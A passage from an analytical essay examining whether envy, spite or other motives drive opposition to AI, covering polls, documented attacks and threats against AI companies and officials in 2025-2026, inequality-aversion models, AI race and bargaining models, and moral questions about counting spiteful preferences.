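Shoss and Ciarlante explain the finding by status anxiety, which is fear for one's own place rather than envy. Losing one's position has worse consequences in an unequal society, so people watch more closely for anything that might disrupt it. The finding is a correlation between countries, which differ in many ways besides inequality. It also concerns a belief that AI will destroy jobs, which someone could hold without wanting to stop AI or make anyone poorer.

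Americans expect the losses from AI to fall on people who are already disadvantaged. In *Inequality Inertia Projected*, a 2026 experiment, 8,141 people read descriptions of workers and judged how likely AI was to replace them. They saw a significantly greater risk for less educated workers, even after the researchers accounted for occupation. The difference was larger among people who thought society was very unequal and among those with little exposure to AI. It was largest among people of high social and economic status, who say they stand to lose less.

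### What polls cannot show

Polls record how many people oppose something, but rarely what they would give up to prevent it. The question about tax rebates comes closest to putting a price on opposition, but it measures what people would accept to allow construction, not what they would pay to prevent it. It also combines every objection in one figure, so it cannot separate dislike of the owner's profit from dislike of noise.

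A better test would keep the local effects the same and change only the owner's gain. Pollsters could describe to everyone a data centre with the same noise, water use, bills and tax payments, but tell a random half of respondents that its owners would make ten times as much money. If support were lower in that half, the size of the gain itself would be a likely reason, although some people might worry about the power such wealth brings or think the town should have bargained for more. Asking respondents to give up part of their own rebate to block the project would show how much the gain mattered to them.

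Wording can also make a motive look stronger than it is. TrueDot asked half of its sample how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57 percent said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether these positions had influenced them at all, then asked only those who said yes how much. Only 33 percent of that half reported any influence. Asking people directly how much AI companies' wealth bothers them could inflate the answer in the same way, though their reluctance to admit envy or spite could lower it.

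## Sabotage and violence against AI: what the cases show about motive

A person who attacks an AI company or threatens an official risks prison, unlike someone answering a poll. Only a few people did this in 2025 and 2026. Those who gave a reason wrote about human extinction, war, surveillance, the environment or a wrong they believed a company had committed. None said they wanted to make richer people worse off for its own sake. However, few people would admit to wanting that, and some attackers gave no reason.

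### Attacks and threats in 2025 and 2026

The best-documented case is the attack on Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a firebomb at his home in San Francisco. Later that morning, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters. Nobody was hurt. According to an FBI agent's sworn statement in *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026), Moreno-Gama was carrying a three-part document. The first part stated that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and listed the names and addresses of people who appeared to be AI executives, board members and investors. The second discussed "our impending extinction". The third was a letter telling Altman that, if he lived, he should treat his survival as a divine sign to redeem himself.

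Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty in May to attempted murder and other state charges (AP, *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*). In July his lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). If so, the document may be sincere but still be unreliable evidence of why he acted.

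The document fits fear best, since its author describes AI as a threat to everyone's life. The letter also suggests retribution, because only someone who has done wrong needs to redeem himself. It fits spite less well, since a purely spiteful attacker would have no reason to care whether Altman became a better person. The list of targets is ambiguous, because someone who hated the rich and someone who wanted to stop AI could both have listed executives and investors. *A Silent Escalation* (Lubrano, 2026) reports that months before the attack, Moreno-Gama had suggested "Luigi'ing" chief executives, a reference to Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors accuse of killing the head of the health insurer UnitedHealthcare in 2024.

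Four days before the attack on Altman, someone fired 13 shots into the home of Ron Gibson, a city councillor in Indianapolis who had backed a data centre. Neither he nor his son was injured. A note on the doorstep read "No data centers" but gave no reason for opposing them. Abrams (2026), in *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy*, calls the note the only immediate indication of the motive.

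Other local officials have received threats. Gizchina's *Rising Tensions* (2026) describes a township treasurer in Michigan who resigned in tears at a public meeting after death threats over a large data centre project. *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) reports threats against officials elsewhere and arrests of residents at public meetings. An arrest at a meeting is not evidence of violence, so these arrests should not be counted as violent incidents.

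Staff at AI companies have also received threats. In April, a man who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a false name allegedly threatened its employees' children as "punishment" for what he said was a theft (Ellis, Elinson and Li (2026), in *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*). The same month, another man slipped into Anthropic's lobby and told a guard that one of the company's executives was going to be killed. He said he had come to warn someone, and police made no arrest.

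In Europe, anarchist groups have mostly attacked infrastructure. *War Against Technology* (Lubrano, 2026) describes an arson attack in November 2025 on the construction site of an AI campus in Meudon, France. The attackers accused its owner, the data centre company Equinix, of complicity in mass surveillance and genocide. In January 2026, an anarchist network called Vulkangruppe attacked power cables in Berlin, cutting off electricity to 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses. It presented the attack as resistance to the fossil fuel industry and to the energy demands of AI data centres.

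In September 2026, about ten people smashed windows and sprayed graffiti at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. Vandals also damaged a nearby building belonging to an AI company. According to *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (Wilkins, 2026), one slogan was "burn the data centers".

### The reasons attackers gave

The table lists the seven cases in which someone attacked or threatened a target because of its connection with AI, or appears to have done so.

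| Date | Target | Stated reason | Type of reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | AI campus in Meudon | Complicity in surveillance and genocide | War and state power |
| January 2026 | Power cables in Berlin | Fossil fuels and the energy use of data centres | Environment |
| 6 April 2026 | Councillor in Indianapolis | None beyond "No data centers" | Probably local harm |
| 10 April 2026 | Sam Altman and OpenAI | Human extinction | Fear |
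| April 2026 | Families of Anthropic staff | "Punishment" for an alleged theft | Retribution |
| Reported August 2026 | Township treasurer in Michigan | None reported beyond the data centre project | Probably local harm |
| September 2026 | Mila and an AI company in Montreal | None beyond slogans | Unknown |

One person cited extinction and none cited lost work, although people do give that reason online. The Soufan Center (2025), a security research organisation, found that one of the most common themes in online opposition to data centres was a call to destroy them before they destroyed people's livelihoods.

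Hatred of elites is harder to count because it overlaps with other motives. Lubrano notes that anarchists who oppose technology often describe it as serving the state and its "techno-elites", and the accusations against Equinix fit that view. According to Abrams, Vulkangruppe called Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, a "techno-fascist" when it sabotaged a Tesla factory in 2024. In both cases the stated objection is to what powerful people do, not how much money they have, but someone who resents wealth might give that objection because it sounds more respectable.

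The choice of targets gives a little more evidence about motive. Envy should lead people to attack those far ahead of them, such as the owners of AI companies. A township treasurer is not an obvious object of envy, and the Berlin attack mainly hurt ordinary households. But attackers may also choose targets that are easy to reach. A councillor usually has less protection than a billionaire, so an attack on a councillor does not show that the attacker did not envy billionaires.

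People can also easily infer a motive from little evidence. In June, the FBI said it had disrupted a plot to attack a martial arts event at the White House. Abrams cites an affidavit alleging that one of the suspects had been in contact with a group whose complaints included data centres' use of communities' water. This shows what some of the suspect's contacts believed, but it does not make the plot an attack on AI.

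Some attacks on technology had little to do with AI in particular. Lubrano lists attacks in April on a technology centre under construction in Pisa and on electrical facilities near Bourges that supplied arms factories. The anarchist cells that claimed them denounced the links between technology, research and war. Including these attacks would make political objections to war the largest category, but would not add a case of declared spite.

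### Inequality in online threats

Inequality comes up more often in online posts than in the attackers' own statements. The Soufan Center's *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026) describes a survey of anti-AI posts on social media. In much of the commentary, users expected AI to concentrate wealth in the hands of a few dozen people. They also complained that companies and governments were indifferent to AI's consequences and that decisions about it were undemocratic.

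A small but growing number of the posts were violent, and physical sabotage of data centres was the most common threat. The Soufan Center does not say whether the people who made threats also complained about wealth. Posts chosen because they oppose AI cannot show how common such views are among the public. Some users praised the man accused of attacking Altman, but far fewer than had praised Mangione.

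### Three explanations for the violence

Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, a scholar of political violence, argues that AI can create the conditions for violence even if violent people never use it. His framework, which Abrams and the Soufan Center both summarise, distinguishes three kinds of grievance. The first is about the economic order, including lost jobs and concentrated wealth. The second is about the power of states and institutions, and the third is about damage to people's social and personal lives.

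Two further conditions make these grievances more dangerous. One is an "accountability gap": when an AI system contributes to a harmful decision, people may be unable to identify one person who made it. Lubrano explains that this can redirect anger from an algorithm to visible people and buildings. The other is a "tempo problem", which arises when technology changes faster than governments can regulate it or compensate those it harms.

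Most of the attacks fit the second kind of grievance. The Meudon attackers objected to surveillance and war, and someone who expects extinction may think governments have failed to prevent it. Local opposition to data centres can involve the first and second kinds, since residents may worry about their bills and feel that officials ignore them. None of the seven cases clearly fits the third kind.

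The framework also predicts that as executives improve their security, attackers will turn to officials with less protection. The Indianapolis shooting happened four days before the attack on Altman, so it cannot have been a response to any precautions executives took after that attack, even though it looks like an example of this shift. The attacker may simply have been angry about a local decision.

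The framework can cover envy, since concentrated wealth is one of its economic grievances. But it does not distinguish a person who wants a fair share of the wealth from one who wants the owners to lose it. It also describes conditions that affect millions of people, almost none of whom become violent, so it cannot explain why a particular person did.

Jordyn Abrams, a researcher at George Washington University, has offered two other explanations, the first of which is distrust of institutions. She cites surveys in which 17 percent of Americans trusted the federal government to do what is right always or most of the time, and 15 percent trusted AI companies to make decisions about AI. She argues that people who think government and technology companies are too close may conclude that nobody will listen, and a few may then see violence as the only answer.

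There is some evidence that official channels have narrowed. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Officials nationwide face death threats and gunfire over AI data center projects* reports that councils have closed public comment. But it also reports that more than 500 towns have restricted construction, which suggests that many opponents have lawfully got at least part of what they wanted.

Abrams's second explanation is apocalyptic rhetoric. *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (Abrams, 2026) argues that people who expect the end of the world tolerate more risk and may support extreme action to prevent it. Abrams notes that AI executives, including Altman himself, have warned of disaster. Her examples are Moreno-Gama, who told podcast reporters that AI would probably end the human race, and the Zizians, a cult-like group that authorities have linked to six deaths.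 The group's leader came to see AI as a threat to humanity and embraced violence to stop it. But those deaths did not result from attacks on AI companies, so the group is weak evidence about why people attack them.

Apocalyptic rhetoric may help explain the attack on Altman, but it would not explain a shooting over a local data centre, for which distrust is a more plausible explanation. No one has tested either explanation by comparing attackers with peaceful people who hold the same beliefs. Distrust of AI companies and fear of extinction are both common, so these beliefs alone cannot explain why only a few people turn to violence.

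If the warnings are accurate, toning them down would also have a downside. Abrams accepts that companies should be open about risks, but wants them to discuss the risks soberly.

### The comparison with the Luddites

The attacks have revived comparisons with the Industrial Revolution. Lundberg, in *Violence Against AI Has Started, and It is Following a Familiar Pattern*, sees one pattern in the scattered incidents and warns that today's disorganised grievances could become organised. The English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines from 1811 onwards, when trade unions were illegal. In a 1952 essay, *The Machine Breakers*, the historian Eric Hobsbawm called such tactics "collective bargaining by riot". Workers damaged machines to press employers over wages and conditions, and often had no particular objection to the machines themselves. The sabotage was strategic, and an employer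 could end it by agreeing to better terms. The recent attackers do not seem to have offered any such deal. In this respect the Luddites were more like the many peaceful opponents of data centres who say they would accept one on better terms.

### The argument against violence within the AI safety movement

Organisations that warn about extinction condemned the attack on Altman. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, said "violence and intimidation of any kind" had no place in the debate, as Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) reports. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems, said Moreno-Gama had no role in the group. He had joined its online forum about two years earlier and posted about 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but one had been flagged as "ambiguous".

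Critics sometimes say that anyone who really expects extinction should be willing to use violence to prevent it. People in the movement usually reply that violence would not work, because many companies in several countries are developing advanced AI and an attack on one would not stop the others. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the most pessimistic writers on the subject, call instead for an international treaty. A treaty requires the cooperation of governments and the public, and attacks make both less likely to listen. Attacks may also encourage the authorities to treat peaceful critics as a threat. Abrams reports that American law enforcement has already begun to monitor local opposition to data centres.

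This argument depends on what violence would achieve, so it may not persuade someone who misjudges the consequences. Aguirre's statement rules out violence regardless of the consequences. The argument suggests that attacks are a bad way to prevent extinction, but people often choose bad means to ends they sincerely want, so a futile attack is not evidence of spite.

### Surveys of the wish to destroy

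Some people do seem to want destruction for its own sake. The political scientists Michael Bang Petersen, Mathias Osmundsen and Kevin Arceneaux call a related attitude the "need for chaos". They measure it by asking people how much they agree with statements such as "I think society should be burned to the ground". In a 2018 draft of their research, 24 percent of Americans agreed with that statement.

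The published version, from 2023, explains the need for chaos mainly as a search for status. People who care about status but feel pushed to the margins may hope to rise if the existing order collapses, which would make destruction a means to an end. But a 2021 study of Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States by Arceneaux and colleagues found signs of different types of people. Some wanted to rebuild society, while others seemed to enjoy destruction itself.

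The second type is closer to spite, although its target is society as a whole and not only people who are better off. The surveys were not about AI, and the 2023 study measured willingness to share hostile political rumours, which is far easier and less risky than carrying out an attack. The surveys show that some people have a taste for destruction, but not that it motivated anyone in the seven cases.

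Polls on political violence have a similar problem. In December 2024, Emerson College asked 1,000 American voters about the killing of the head of UnitedHealthcare. Seventeen percent called the killer's actions acceptable, as did 41 percent of those under 30. But people who excuse a killing may be unwilling to commit one, and voters under 30 were only a fraction of the sample.

Questions with fixed answers can also exaggerate support for violence, because when few people hold a view, a small number of careless respondents can greatly inflate the estimate. Suppose that 3 percent of people support violence, but 15 percent of respondents pick "yes" or "no" at random. Half of the careless respondents will pick "yes", which adds 7.5 percentage points, and the poll will report support of about 10 percent. In a 2022 study of American attitudes, Sean Westwood and colleagues accounted for inattentive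 respondents and made the questions more specific. Their median estimate of support for partisan violence was 2.9 percent, compared with 18.5 percent in earlier research.

Surveys of workplace sabotage need similar care. In 2025, Writer, a company that sells AI software to businesses, published a survey in which 31 percent of employees said they were sabotaging their employer's AI strategy, though sabotage could include simply refusing to use AI tools. An employee may refuse because a tool works badly or because it might replace them, and neither reason involves a wish to harm anyone. Writer also has a commercial interest in the subject, since companies worried about such resistance may pay for help overcoming it.

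### What seven cases can support

Only four of the seven cases come with a stated reason for opposing the target, and none of those reasons is spiteful. If the four were a random sample of attacks on AI, every attacker had told the truth, and 53 percent of all attacks were spiteful, there would be about a one in twenty chance of finding no spiteful attack among the four. The absence of declared spite is therefore compatible with spite being very rare or quite common.

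The sample is also not random. Lubrano notes that no comprehensive database of attacks on technology exists, and that these attacks often appear in existing databases under other headings, such as left-wing or environmental extremism. Attacks on famous people receive far more coverage than damage to cables. Groups that claim responsibility write for an audience and have good reason to present themselves as defenders of the public.

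The cases show that people can attack AI targets for reasons unrelated to inequality, since fear of extinction would remain even if everyone shared equally in the gains from AI. They also show that the same target can attract people with different grievances. They cannot show what share of attackers felt envy or spite, and they are even weaker evidence about the motives of the millions of people who oppose AI peacefully.

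Better evidence could come from trials, private messages and interviews, where people may be less guarded than in a manifesto. Researchers could also compare attackers with peaceful opponents who share their beliefs and circumstances. With many more cases, they could study which targets attackers choose. Among targets with similar protection, attackers motivated by envy should choose the richest people, while those who want to stop AI should choose the people most important to its development.

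## When an unequal AI future looks worse than none

Someone can reject an unequal AI future without wanting to harm anyone. In the Fehr-Schmidt model, a person with an average dislike of having less than others may prefer no AI, or even ruin for everybody, to an unequal future that doubles their own income. People tolerate far wider gaps than the model predicts, so it is a poor guide to how they would respond. Rivalry and distrust better explain refusals to compromise over AI, and neither requires spite.

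### A future with incomes of 2 and 10

Suppose two people each have an income of 1 today. With advanced AI, one would have 2 and the other 10. If the poorer person's α, the weight on having less, equals the published average of 0.467, their utility in the AI future is

2 − 0.467 × (10 − 2) = −1.74

The person who would end up poorer has a utility of 1 today, since the incomes are equal, and would have a utility of 0 if both people had nothing. That person would therefore turn down a doubled income to keep things as they are, and would even prefer both having nothing to the unequal future.

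More generally, if the poorer person has x and the richer person has k times as much, the poorer person's utility is

x × [1 − α(k − 1)]

The poorer person's utility is negative when k, the ratio of the richer person's income to theirs, is greater than 1 + 1/α, or about 3.1. Raising both incomes in proportion doesn't help, because it multiplies the utility by the same factor and leaves it negative. With incomes of 20 and 100, the poorer person's utility would drop to −17.4.

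It takes less inequality in an AI future to make someone prefer today than to make them prefer ruin. A person with 2 would prefer today once the richer person had more than about 4.1, but would prefer ruin only above about 6.3. To take an all-or-nothing position, a person only has to prefer today to the unequal future, since stopping AI would leave people with what they have now.

Both results depend heavily on α. In tasks where one person chooses how to divide money, the average α is about 0.24, which gives a utility of 0.08 in the AI future. That is worse than today but slightly better than ruin. The median of all estimates, 0.12, gives a utility of 1.04, so a person with this α would slightly prefer the AI future to today.

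### Why few people would choose ruin

Real gaps are much wider than 3.1 to 1. Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century* puts the US Gini coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth, and reports that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt. For large groups, the model averages a person's gaps to everyone else, so it predicts that anyone with less than about 32 percent of the average would prefer that everybody had nothing. If people compared wealth, this would include at least that quarter of Americans. But even people who tell pollsters that society should burn rarely act on it.

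One likely reason is that people don't compare themselves with a single rich person. Suppose AI gives 99 people in a town of 100 an income of 2 and the other person an income of 10. Each of the 99 is behind the other residents by an average of only 8/99, so their utility is 1.96, almost double today's. They would prefer to return to today's incomes only if the rich resident's income exceeded about 214. If people compare themselves mostly with neighbours and colleagues, the wealth of distant people matters even less. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, an essay on wealth after advanced AI, describes a future in which the very rich move to a gated planet, so most people never meet anyone richer than themselves.

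Getting zero in a laboratory experiment is also different from having nothing. A person who refuses £2 to deprive a stranger of £8 keeps everything they already owned, whereas a person with nothing at all cannot eat.

In the model, every unit of money is also equally valuable, although the first units buy food and the last ones buy luxuries. Economists often account for this difference by using the logarithm of income. In the example, the poorer person's utility with AI is then ln 2 − 0.467 × ln 5 = −0.06, compared with 0 today. They would still narrowly reject AI. They would never choose ruin, because the logarithm approaches minus infinity as income approaches zero.

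Whether a person considers an unequal AI future worse than none can depend on whether they think AI's owners earned their fortunes or were lucky. Anyone who chose ruin for the whole world would also be choosing it for people poorer than themselves, which a two-person example leaves out.

### Accepting disaster to stop a rival

The people and companies building AI face a different choice, because they can gamble on winning. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which the first team to build advanced AI gets a payoff of 1 if it succeeds, but every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds, each losing team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, a measure of how much worse a team rates a rival's success than its own. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and rates a rival's success as badly as a disaster if e is 1.

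Suppose a team can be sure of beating its rival by accepting a risk p of disaster, and that otherwise the rival will succeed safely. Gambling is worth 1 − p on average and conceding is worth 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity, so the team gambles whenever p is less than e. A team with an enmity of 0.3 would accept up to a 30 percent risk of disaster rather than concede. If the rival's project also carries a risk q, conceding is worth (1 − q)(1 − e), and the limit rises to e + q − eq. With a q of 0.2, the same team would accept up to a 44 percent risk.

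A person can have high enmity without hating anyone. Someone who cares only about their own income, and who would get 10 by winning, 2 by losing and 0 in a disaster, has an enmity of 0.8, because losing is worth a fifth as much as winning. If that person also has the average α and β, their enmity rises to about 1.24, which means they would prefer a disaster to losing. Armstrong and colleagues mention enmities above 1 but do not analyse them.

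In the full model, each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. When all teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it only by choosing a safety below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth at most s − Δ to the runner-up, while conceding is worth (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between teams. The runner-up therefore concedes as long as s is no greater than Δ/e, and the leader chooses that level, or full safety if its lead is at least e. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader accepts a 70 percent risk of disaster.

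The table gives the average risk of disaster from the model's formulas when capability varies evenly between 0 and 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering it by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. Adding teams usually increases the risk, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

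The risk is lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Knowing that it is weak gives a team a reason to gamble, and a leader has a reason to hurry if it knows a rival is close behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also reports that trailing makes players less careful.

In the model, all teams choose once, at the same time, so they cannot respond to one another. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) lets firms decide over time when to stop. When the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rivals do. A firm that won't stop alone is only protecting its profits in this model, though it may look stubborn or hostile to an outsider.

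One company's restraint may also achieve little. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three AI companies that race through a period of very rapid progress in 18 months. A common rule on how much they devote to research would stretch that period to 69 months. If only one company held back, the others would not slow down, because they would still gain as much from speeding up.

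### How spite affects bargaining

Rivals usually have something to gain from a deal. Goldstein explains why in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, using a standard political science model in which two parties either divide a pot of resources or fight over all of it. Suppose the pot is 100, each side has an even chance of winning, and each side loses 10 by fighting. Each side expects 40 from a fight, so both prefer any split that gives each more than 40.

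Spite makes such a deal harder to reach. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton point out in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* that a spiteful party minds its losses from a conflict less, because the other side suffers too, and finds victory more rewarding, because the other side ends up with less. Suppose each side values an outcome at its own resources minus half of the other's. A fight is then worth 20 to each, and each side demands at least 46.7 to settle. The range of acceptable shares shrinks from 20 units to fewer than 7, which makes it easier to misjudge an offer and end up fighting. If each side weighs the other's resources as heavily as its own, the only deal both would accept is an exactly equal split, which is no better for either than fighting.

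When only one side is spiteful, a deal remains possible, but the spiteful side holds out for more. Macé and colleagues suggest that spite can therefore be an advantage, since others may give way to a party that seems ready to bear heavy losses.

Inequality aversion has the opposite effect in this example. A fight leaves one side far ahead of the other, so a person with the average α and β values fighting at almost zero and would settle for as little as 24 of the 100. Inequality-averse people reject low offers in the ultimatum game because refusing leaves both players equal. Their willingness to reject an unequal deal on AI depends on whether they expect refusal to lead to equality or to someone else's victory.

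Macé and colleagues define spite broadly enough to include vengefulness and hatred of particular groups. They think that few people want to do serious harm to others in general, but that the wish to punish wrongdoing is found everywhere and that many people want to harm outsiders. Hatred of a rival country may therefore be a greater obstacle to AI agreements than spite towards people in general.

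Wars can also start without spite. Goldstein notes that two sides may disagree about who would win, or may not trust each other to keep a deal. Trust is especially difficult when one side is quickly becoming stronger, because it may later demand better terms.

### Sabotage between states

Fear of a stronger rival may lead states to consider sabotage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect governments to threaten to disable any foreign AI project that could give its owner unchallenged power. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. A rival's project is dangerous because the rival might use its AI to dominate other states or might lose control of it. Governments would hope never to have to carry out the threat.

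The sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe is strategic, since its purpose is self-protection. They want governments to spare ordinary consumer AI services and to use inspections to find out which projects are dangerous. A spiteful government would have no reason to spare a rival's harmless services, and an inspection that found a project safe would not satisfy it.

A state that fears losing may also take enormous risks. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which implied that losing to an adversary was worse than risking nuclear war. They warn that officials in an AI race might accept a 10 percent or higher risk of losing control. In the race model, a state accepts a 10 percent risk once its enmity is slightly above 0.1, which represents only a mild preference for winning.

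Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set a limit of three in a million on the risk of igniting the atmosphere. Germany had already lost the war by the time of the test, so the scientists no longer had to fear that it would build the bomb first.

Threats of sabotage could lead to the war they are meant to prevent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI capabilities are harder to count than planes or missiles, so states may disagree about who is ahead. Even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make a government quick to attack in a crisis. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing is in nobody's interest and that cooperation is safer, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence. This argument should persuade a state that mainly wants to survive, but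 not one with an enmity above 1, which would rather see a disaster than a rival's success.

### Reasons to refuse that need no spite

Members of the public may reject any future in which a few people own AI, even though they are not usually competing to build it themselves. One reason is fear that the inequality would be permanent. Trammell explains that new machines today make workers more valuable because someone has to operate them. This raises wages and limits the share of the economy's income that goes to owners of capital. If AI and robots could do all the work, that limit would disappear.

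Nearly all income would then go to owners of capital, and ownership is already very unequal. About 42 percent of Americans own no stocks. Trammell estimates that even if everyone paid the same tax rate, saved the same share of their income and earned the same return, the Gini coefficient for income might settle at around 0.95. The highest recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. If the rich also saved more and earned higher returns, as they do now, the gap would keep growing. Trammell concludes that little except a highly progressive global tax on capital could stop this. Someone who accepts today's inequality because their children might catch up could reasonably object to a future without that chance.

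People may also fear losing power. The Intelligence Curse, a series of essays, argues that governments and companies treat people well partly because they need them. Workers can leave for another employer, and a state without productive citizens has no economy or army. If AI replaced people in these roles, they would lose much of their bargaining power. The essays compare this situation to that of countries rich in oil or other resources, which tend to have worse governments. A person with this fear might reject an AI future that doubled their income because they would have no way to defend that income later.

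The same loss of power makes promises to share hard to enforce. Huang and Manning warn in *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth* that by the time people need redistribution, those who control AI may be too powerful to tax. Suppose someone has an income of 1 today. A company promises them 5 after AI arrives, and they expect 0.2 if it breaks the promise. Even if they have no envy, and value income by its logarithm, they should accept only if they think the promise is at least 50 percent likely to hold. If they want to refuse, they may have to do so now, because they may be unable to stop AI once its owners no longer need their consent.

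These fears are reasons to prefer today's world, but not necessarily to prefer extinction. In one online discussion, a commenter expected the powerful to give everyone else only charity, but still preferred that future to human extinction. Another feared something worse than extinction because they thought power tends to make people cruel. Both commenters feared what the powerful would do, and neither complained that others would be better off, though two individual opinions don't show how common either view is.

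### Whether abundance answers the objection

The main reply to these fears is that AI could make everyone much richer. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) makes this argument with a simple economic model in which AI lowers the wages of workers it can replace and raises the wages of workers it helps. Because total output grows, a tax on the workers who gain can leave every worker better off. The model shows that such a policy is possible, but not that a government would adopt it.

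The essay in Astral Codex Ten suggests that growth might be so great that even slight redistribution would let the poor live in luxury. It also says governments would be fairly likely to tax the rich enough to bring about equality eventually, because voters might be less tolerant of immortal plutocrats than of today's billionaires.

Whether abundance satisfies an inequality-averse person depends on how they value money. In the original model, abundance cannot help a poorer person once the richer person's income is more than 3.1 times theirs. If people instead value income logarithmically, someone whose income doubles will accept a ratio of up to 4.4, and someone whose income rises tenfold will accept almost 140.

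Even in the original model, average utility can be higher in a very unequal future. If everyone has the average α and β, average utility equals average income multiplied by 1 − 0.798G, where G is the Gini coefficient. If G rose from today's 0.42 to 0.95, average income would have to grow to about 2.7 times its current level to keep average utility the same. A larger increase would raise average utility, although the poorest people's own utility could still fall.

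Abundance is a weaker answer to the fear of losing power. The Intelligence Curse accepts that abundance would soften the effects of inequality, but argues that greed and competition have no natural limit. The essays point out that tensions between countries have grown despite record wealth. The prospect of greater wealth offers little reassurance to someone who doubts that the rich will share it.

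### Whether sharing would change minds

In the worked example, if the richer person gave 1.42 of their 10 to the poorer person, the poorer person would have 3.42 and would prefer the AI future to today. A higher α would require a larger transfer, but never more than 4, which would leave both people with 6. So anyone who rejects an AI future even with equal incomes must have a reason other than inequality, such as spite, fear of AI itself or doubt that the transfer would arrive.

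Sharing could also make a race between companies safer. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add a pledge to the race model under which the winner donates part of any enormous profits to good causes. The losers then have less to fear from a rival's success. If the winner donates a share τ, and the losers' enmity towards the donations is d, their enmity in the race falls from e to

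e × (1 − τ) / (1 − τd)

For example, suppose e is 0.8, d is 0.2, and the winner pledges to donate half. Enmity falls to 0.44, and a leader with a lead of 0.3 reduces its risk of disaster from 62.5 percent to 32.5 percent. If the losers thought the donations were as bad as a disaster (d = 1), the pledge would have no effect.

Bova and colleagues find that companies often gain by joining the pledge, especially when the race is most dangerous. To stop anyone from benefiting without signing, the pledge could take effect only if every competitor signs. But the winner might become powerful enough to obstruct the courts and break its promise, so the pledge has the same enforcement problem as any other deal.

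Polls suggest that more people want to share AI's wealth than to stop AI. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) reports that 39.9 percent of 1,000 adults wanted policymakers to tax AI and pay people a dividend, while 17.7 percent wanted a strictly enforced ban on using AI. Respondents could choose both. In a survey by JUST Capital, which studies what the public expects of companies, 65 percent said everyone should get a direct financial benefit from the wealth AI companies create, including 75 percent of Democrats and 62 percent of Republicans.

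None of these polls asked supporters of a ban whether a guaranteed share would change their minds. The closest evidence concerns data centres, where safety rules and promises to cover electricity costs reduced opposition. But a promise about AI wealth may not have to be kept for years, so people could not check it as soon as they can check a monthly electricity bill.

Companies can also change their plans before that. As Astral Codex Ten recounts, OpenAI originally capped investors' returns at 100 times their money and assigned any further profits to its nonprofit arm. It later announced plans to move to a more conventional for-profit structure. People who had relied on the cap would have had good reason to distrust OpenAI's next commitment.

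Huang and Manning would give people ownership early, for example through a national fund that holds shares in AI companies, so that they don't have to rely on promises. OpenAI has since proposed a public wealth fund of this kind, according to the Collective Intelligence Project. In the June survey that Diamant describes, most Americans supported a more radical version, which would require AI companies to transfer half their stock to a public fund. Someone who distrusts a promise of future payments might accept shares now. But a company or government powerful enough to break a promise might also be able to take the shares back.

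## Whether spiteful and envious preferences should count morally

Preference utilitarianism is the view that the best outcome is the one that satisfies people's preferences most in total. Taken literally, it counts a person's wish to see a neighbour ruined. Philosophers have proposed several rules for excluding such wishes, but the best-known ones either need a moral standard from outside the theory or exclude kind wishes as well. Envy is harder to deal with than spite, because someone who wants to bring down a richer person may also believe that the inequality is wrong, and some philosophers think inequality is bad even when it harms nobody.

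### Harsanyi's case for excluding malice

In 1977 the economist John Harsanyi defended a form of preference utilitarianism. He asked which society people would choose if they had an equal chance of ending up in any position in it. He argued that a rational person would choose the society with the highest average utility, so we should make moral judgements by the same standard. He measured utility by people's preferences because he thought that what is good for someone ultimately depends on what that person wants.

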